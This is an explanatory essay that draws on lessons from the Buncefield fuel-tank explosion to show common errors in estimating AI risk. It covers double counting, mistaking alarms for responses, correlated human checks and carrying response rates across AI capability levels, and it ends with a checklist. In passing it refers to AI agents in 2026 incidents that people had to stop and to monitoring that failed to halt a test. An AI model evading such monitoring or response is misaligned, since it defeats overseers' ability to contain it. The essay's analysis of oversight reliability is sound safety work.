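In December 2005 a fuel tank at Buncefield in England overflowed for about 26 minutes, and the vapour exploded. Regulators then asked operators of similar sites to calculate the risk of another overflow by multiplying the probabilities that successive protections fail. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes the mistakes in those calculations. Engineers who knew their own tanks made these mistakes, and most of the mistakes are easy to repeat when estimating the risk from AI.

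Counting the off-switch in both P and R counts the response twice. Some operators made the same mistake when they argued that few people would be near the tank because the site had few staff, and then gave the low staffing again as a reason why deaths were unlikely. If the double counting lowers P at Level 3 by a third, the contribution of Level 3 in the worked example falls from 6.5% to 4.3%.

Past data can lead to a less obvious kind of double counting. Chambers and Pearson warn that historical error rates already include the effect of whatever safety measures were in use. Hugging Face was already using AI to sort its alerts in July 2026, so an estimator who takes the company's detection time and shortens it because "defenders will have AI" counts that AI twice.

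**Counting an alarm as a response is a mistake.** Many operators counted an alarm as protection without saying who would hear it or how that person would stop the fuel. Others relied on an alarm connected to the same gauge whose failure had caused the overflow. OpenAI's alert of 27 June worked, but nobody stopped the test. If an AI becomes dangerous because its monitoring failed, the estimator can't also rely on that monitoring to catch it.

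Treating checks as independent understates the chance that both fail when they tend to fail together. At one site, a second worker checked the first one's reading of the tank. The operator assumed an error rate of one in a thousand for each and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But people who work together tend to make the same mistakes, and the second worker may trust the first.

A widely used method from the nuclear industry, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, corrects for this. If a person fails at a task with probability k when working independently, the probability of failure after a colleague has already failed is

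a + (1 − a)k

where a is the degree of dependence. The method sets a at 0, 5%, 14%, 50% or 100%. With the 50% that it calls high dependence, the two tank workers fail together about once in 2,000 cases, 500 times as often as the operator claimed. If two reviewers of AI alerts each miss 10% of real ones, both miss 1% if they are independent and 5.5% if they are highly dependent.

These settings are rough. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that nobody documented a basis for them, although engineers have used them for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated *a* from students running a simulated nuclear plant and got values between about 20% and 100% for eight pairs of tasks. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, and in every pair at least one student had failed both tasks, which favours high values. The results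 are not reliable enough to supply a precise number, but zero looks like the wrong default.

The *stages* of a response differ because all of them have to succeed. Ignoring what they have in common makes the estimate of R too low, which is the multi-stage fallacy applied to the response.

**Carrying R from one level to another.** Some operators estimated the probability that a vapour cloud would ignite at a field of fuel tanks from data on blowouts at offshore platforms, which are very different sites. The equivalent error for AI is to assume that because people stopped the agents of July 2026, they would stop anything similar. In the worked example, using the Level 2 figure of 0.87 at Level 3 as well cuts the total risk from 11% to 6%, and using it at Level 4 too cuts the total to 2%. No other error here makes as much difference, and it is easy to make because Level 2 is the only level at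 which anyone has measured a response to a large incident.

**The formula leaves out how people and the AI react to better protection.** Companies that trust their emergency response may release AI sooner or give it more access. In the worked example, faster detection lowers the risk from 11.1% to 8.2%. If it also led companies to take risks that raised the chances of a Level 3 and a Level 4 AI by 37%, to about 0.27 and 0.07, the whole gain would vanish. A credible response could also lower those chances by deterring the AI. Jackson and colleagues list as an open problem that current AI risk models are static, since real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. A simple precaution is to calculate how much P would have to rise to cancel an improvement in R, and consider whether a rise of that size seems likely.

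### A checklist for judging an estimate

| Ask | Be suspicious if |
|---|---|
| Which AI, which responders and what period does it cover? | It says only "human-level AI" or "society" |
| Does it give R for each capability level? | One figure covers everything from a stray coding agent to a superintelligence |
| What counts as a successful response? | Survival is enough, or the harm done by the response itself is missing |
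| Where does each number come from? | It comes from a different kind of AI, from published incidents alone, or from several sources that all copied one |
| Has one fact lowered two inputs? | The off-switch appears in both P and R |
| Which safeguards could fail together? | It multiplies small failure rates without asking what the safeguards share |
| How many incidents does it allow for? | It uses R for one incident to describe a decade |
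| Which input moves the total most? | It gives no range, or moves each input alone and never several together |
| Would companies behave the same if R rose? | It counts a better response as pure gain |
| What would make the estimator revise it? | It has the same R as before a much more capable model came out |
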